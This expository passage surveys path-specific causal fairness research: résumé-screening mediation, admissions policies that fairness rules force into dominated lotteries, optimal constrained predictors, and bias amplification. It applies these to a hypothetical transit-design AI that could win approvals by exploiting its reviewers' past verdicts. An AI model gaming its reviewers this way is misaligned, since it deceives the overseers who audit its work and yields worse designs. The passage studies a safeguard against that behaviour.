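The 49 direct effects need careful interpretation, because a model that reads only a résumé can respond to gender only through something in the résumé. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer gender from names or education, but those are the mediators, so influence through them should count as indirect. The "direct" effect must therefore come from details that the measured mediators miss. They may miss these details because the researchers merged some detailed categories into broader groups before estimating the effects. If they did this with first names, part of a name's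 influence would be counted as direct. The finding that models respond to unstated attributes would still hold, but the division between direct and indirect effects would be less reliable.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check their estimates for a real screening model, because nobody knows the true effects. They propose building models with a known bias through a chosen pathway and testing whether the method recovers it.

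These studies deal with grammar, personal data, stereotypes and hiring, and none applies path-specific methods to a ban on knowledge for safety reasons. The study of personal data comes closest, but its aim was to stop a model from repeating a fact, whereas the transit developers want to stop a fact from influencing a judgement. They could adapt the proposal from *PopResume* by training a small model to exploit its reviewers' past verdicts in a known way, then testing whether an edit removes that influence, does so better than a random edit of the same size, and leaves the model able to use the record of engineering faults.

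## What does a pathway rule cost in the quality of decisions?

Even if developers enforce a pathway rule perfectly, it may make an AI's decisions worse, because the forbidden pathway can carry useful information. The strongest warning comes from research on college admissions. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that causal fairness rules, including path-specific ones, usually lead to policies that every decision maker in a broad class would reject.

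### Policies that nobody would choose

Let A be an applicant's race, X everything the college sees about her, and D the decision, with D = 1 for admission. Let Π be the forbidden routes, and let D(Π, a′) be the decision she would get if her race changed to a′ along those routes only. The college also chooses W, a summary of X that sorts applicants into kinds, such as those with high and low test scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues call a policy path-specifically fair if

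E[D(Π, a′) | W] = E[D | W]

for every race a′ and every value of W. Changing race along the forbidden routes must therefore leave the admission rate unchanged within each kind of applicant. If W = X, this must hold for every set of applicants who look identical to the college.

They judge policies by how many students graduate and how diverse the student body is. Admitting an applicant is worth her chance of graduating, plus a bonus λ if she belongs to an underrepresented group. Decision makers may disagree about λ, as long as none sets it below zero. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if there is another policy within the same limit on places that every decision maker prefers.

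Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every possible population of applicants, every policy that obeys the rule is strongly dominated. A policy that isn't dominated must admit the most promising applicants within each race, down to some cut-off, since otherwise the college could swap a weaker student for a stronger one of the same race. With two races, the college chooses only two cut-offs, and the limit on places means that choosing one determines the other. The fairness condition for one kind of applicant then fixes both. The condition for a second kind can hold only by coincidence, and a slight change in the population would break it.

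Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate this with 100,000 simulated college applicants. A third belong to a disadvantaged group, whose educational opportunities are one standard deviation lower on average. Opportunities affect academic preparation, and both affect test scores. The college sees only race and test score, and it admits half the applicants. With λ = 1/4, admitting a member of the disadvantaged group is worth an extra quarter of a graduate. The researchers computed the best policy under each of five causal fairness rules. In every case, some other policy produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group.

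### How the rule becomes a lottery

Under two of the five rules, counterfactual fairness and a ban on the route from race through opportunities and test scores with W = X, the best policy was to admit every applicant with probability 1/2. The disadvantaged group would get about 16,700 of the 50,000 places, and academic preparation would not affect admission.

The reason is easiest to see for counterfactual fairness. If the applicant with the best chance of admission has an 80% chance, the rule requires this to equal the average chance over all the profiles she might have had as a member of the other race. None of those profiles has a chance above 80%, so they must all have exactly 80%. If she might have had any score at all, then every applicant of the other race has an 80% chance. Everyone else of her own race must match an average over those same profiles, so they have an 80% chance too.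 The rule therefore gives all applicants the same chance, and with places for only half of them, that chance has to be 50% rather than the 80% assumed here.

This argument requires that W = X and that every score be possible in the counterfactual world. Decisions may still depend on information that race does not affect. If the college also knew applicants' ages, it could admit them by age alone, although a fairness rule is not meant to produce that result.

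There is an important exception. If a change of race altered everyone's score by the same number of points, the college could obey counterfactual fairness by setting the two groups' cut-offs that many points apart. In the simulation, the score is

T = 50 + 4E + 4M + EM + 7U,

where E is opportunity, M is preparation and U is chance. Moving a disadvantaged applicant to the other group raises both E and M by 1, so her score rises by 9 + E + M. The college can't see E or M, so it doesn't know how many points to add. Without the EM term the rise would be 8 points for everyone, and a cut-off 8 points lower would satisfy the rule. The lottery therefore results partly from how little the college knows about each applicant. Chiappa and Gillam's correction avoids it because their equations determine what each woman's test score would have been. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect real effects to vary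 between people, which seems right, and it is also the main weakness of that correction.

In the paper's worked example, banning the route through test scores still lets the committee respond to an applicant's actual race. The argument about a single banned route therefore covers only comparisons between scores within the same racial group, and leads to a separate lottery for each group, possibly with different odds.

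### Which weaker rules escape?

Both results assume that the forbidden effect must be exactly zero. If the college tolerates a small effect, a good policy may fall within the limit, and a slight change in the population won't necessarily push it over. Suppose the limit is ε, and the applicant with the best chance of admission would have had each possible profile with probability at least p if she were of the other race. Then applicants of that race with any of those profiles can have a chance of admission at most ε/p below hers. With ε = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the gap can be as large as 50 percentage points. Some methods let the user choose how much influence to remove. *CausalPre* (2025) describes a version that mixes the original data distribution with a corrected one in any proportion.

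The dominance result applies to sets of routes of any size, so constraining fewer routes does not by itself avoid it. The result does require that an applicant's actual and counterfactual profiles can vary separately to some extent. It does not cover a ban on the direct route alone, because that ban leaves the applicant's score unchanged.

| Rule | Almost always dominated? | Forces a lottery? |
|---|---|---|
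| No effect for any set of identical-looking applicants | Yes | Yes, if any score could have been any other |
| No effect within each of a few kinds of applicant | Yes | No |
| No average effect over all applicants | Not covered | No |
| A small effect allowed | Not covered | Not covered |
| No direct effect | Not covered | No |

Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest that policies under Nabi and Shpitser's version of the rule are typically dominated too. But the theorem as stated doesn't cover that version, because it needs at least two kinds of applicant and the version limits an average over everybody. The version may still lead to worse decisions.

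*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) applies a different measure to the same admissions example, comparing a policy's results with those in a counterfactual baseline world. A range of undominated policies count as perfectly fair by that measure, though it doesn't forbid any particular causal pathway.

For rules about averages, Nabi and Benkeser work out the exact cost in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*. Let ψ₀(z) be the best unrestricted prediction for a person with features z, and let Θ be the average forbidden effect in those predictions. Let G(z) measure how strongly a change in the prediction at z changes that effect, and let σ² be the average of G². The most accurate prediction with no forbidden effect is

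ψ*(z) = ψ₀(z) − Θ G(z) / σ²,

and the mean squared error rises by Θ²/σ².

In one of their examples, members of group 1 get predictions 0.75 higher than members of group 0 with the same background, x. Values of x are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and group 1 is more common at high values. An obvious remedy is to treat everyone as a member of group 0, which raises the mean squared error by 0.28. The formula gives σ² ≈ 5.63, so the best correction raises the error by only 0.10. If the developers allowed half the original effect to remain, this increase would be a quarter as large, because it is proportional to the square of the effect removed.

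The best correction preserves accuracy by making its largest changes where they affect few people. At x = 2, only 12% of people belong to group 0, and their predictions rise by 1.12 while those of group 1 fall by 0.15. Nabi and Benkeser warn that some people will bear most of the correction, and suggest that separate rules for different kinds of people may sometimes be more suitable. For decisions with limited places, however, these are the rules that the dominance result covers.

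### Weak influences that training makes strong

So far the loss in decision quality has come from removing an influence that helps the system. Ashurst and colleagues show why developers should check the pathways even when that influence hardly appears in their training data and they might hope to avoid the loss.

In one of their examples, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a test, using only whether their degree is in maths or statistics. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. Since 80% of the men and 20% of the women studied maths, the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012. A model trained with squared error predicts 0.51 and 0.49, which reproduces this gap. But if the model must answer yes or no, and every wrong answer counts equally, it does best by predicting that all the mathematicians will pass and all the statisticians will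 fail. The gap between the predicted pass rates of men and women then grows to 0.6.

In the extreme case of the construction, which is used in a proof, group membership completely determines the feature. The predictions then differ between groups by 1, although the labels (the correct answers in the training data) differ by 0.02.

A causal diagram allows this kind of amplification exactly when some input to the model is statistically connected to the sensitive attribute and could provide information about the model's loss that the other inputs do not. Neither condition depends on the size of the gap in the labels, so a developer who finds almost no gap there can't conclude that the predictions will have none. With squared error, the attribute must also be missing from the inputs, and adding it must be able to improve the predictions. Even with squared error, the music test that is less accurate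 for women produces a gap of 0.04 in the predictions, although there is no gap between women and men in the labels.

The conditions show only that amplification is possible. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models that met the conditions for yes-or-no answers, and 20% of them increased the gap by more than 0.01. Under the stricter conditions for squared error, 16% did.

Real data contain at least one similar pattern. In the Broward County records, Plečko and Bareinboim estimated the direct effect of race on actual reoffending at −0.08 percentage points, with a margin of 2.6. They found a direct effect of 6 points in the COMPAS scores. The company behind the scores may have trained its model on other data, so these estimates do not prove that training created the difference.

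The transit AI faces a similar yes-or-no choice when a design either wins approval or doesn't. Suppose a showpiece is the right choice for 51% of projects whose log favours showpieces and 49% of the rest. Developers who examined the past projects would see almost no connection between the log and the right choice. But an AI rewarded for the right choice would do best to follow the log every time, so swapping the log would change every design. Banning the log's route would remove this influence completely, and the AI's share of right choices would fall only from 51% to 50% if the two kinds of log were equally common. The strength of a forbidden influence is therefore a poor guide to how much worse decisions become when it is removed.

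### The price of a safety ban

Nilforoshan and colleagues object that causal fairness rules can harm the groups they are meant to protect. This part of their case does not apply to a safety ban, because the ban on the log is meant to protect the independence of an audit, not to help plain-service reviewers. They propose dropping the constraint and maximising an objective that includes the value of diversity. The transit developers can't easily do the same, because their objective would have to penalise designs for fooling the reviewers, and if they could recognise such designs, they would not need the ban.

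The argument behind the lottery applies here too. If the rule must hold for each brief and log, and a different panel might have left any log, then the AI's average design must be the same for every log that comes with a given brief. The AI can still follow the brief and use any entries that taste does not affect. How much the ban lowers the quality of the designs therefore depends largely on whether the engineering faults can be separated from the approvals.

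A linear example in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* can be used to quantify the loss of accuracy. If a forbidden direct route and a forbidden route through a mediator each have an effect of 1, and the mediator's other variation has variance 4, then removing the direct route by the paper's method raises the mean squared error by 0.5, and removing the other route as well adds 5.5. Of that 5.5, 4 comes from losing the mediator's information about matters unrelated to the attribute, which in the transit case would be the record of faults. Excluding every variable that taste affects, including the brief, would reduce accuracy further, and *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) warns of the same problem with sensitive attributes.

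Developers also have to avoid measuring the loss by counting approvals. That would overstate the loss, because some of the approvals the AI loses under the ban are ones it won by exploiting its reviewers. Similarly, the path-specific agent in the ice-cream example earned less because it did not barge.

In the earlier audit example, a ban raises the chance that an approved design is good from 50% to 82%. These figures give a rough sense of how much real quality might be worth giving up for the ban. With the ban in place, the share of the AI's designs that are good could fall from 50% to about 18% before an approved design became as unreliable as it was without the ban. But reviewers would then be rejecting two thirds of the AI's designs, and the city would be getting far fewer good stations.
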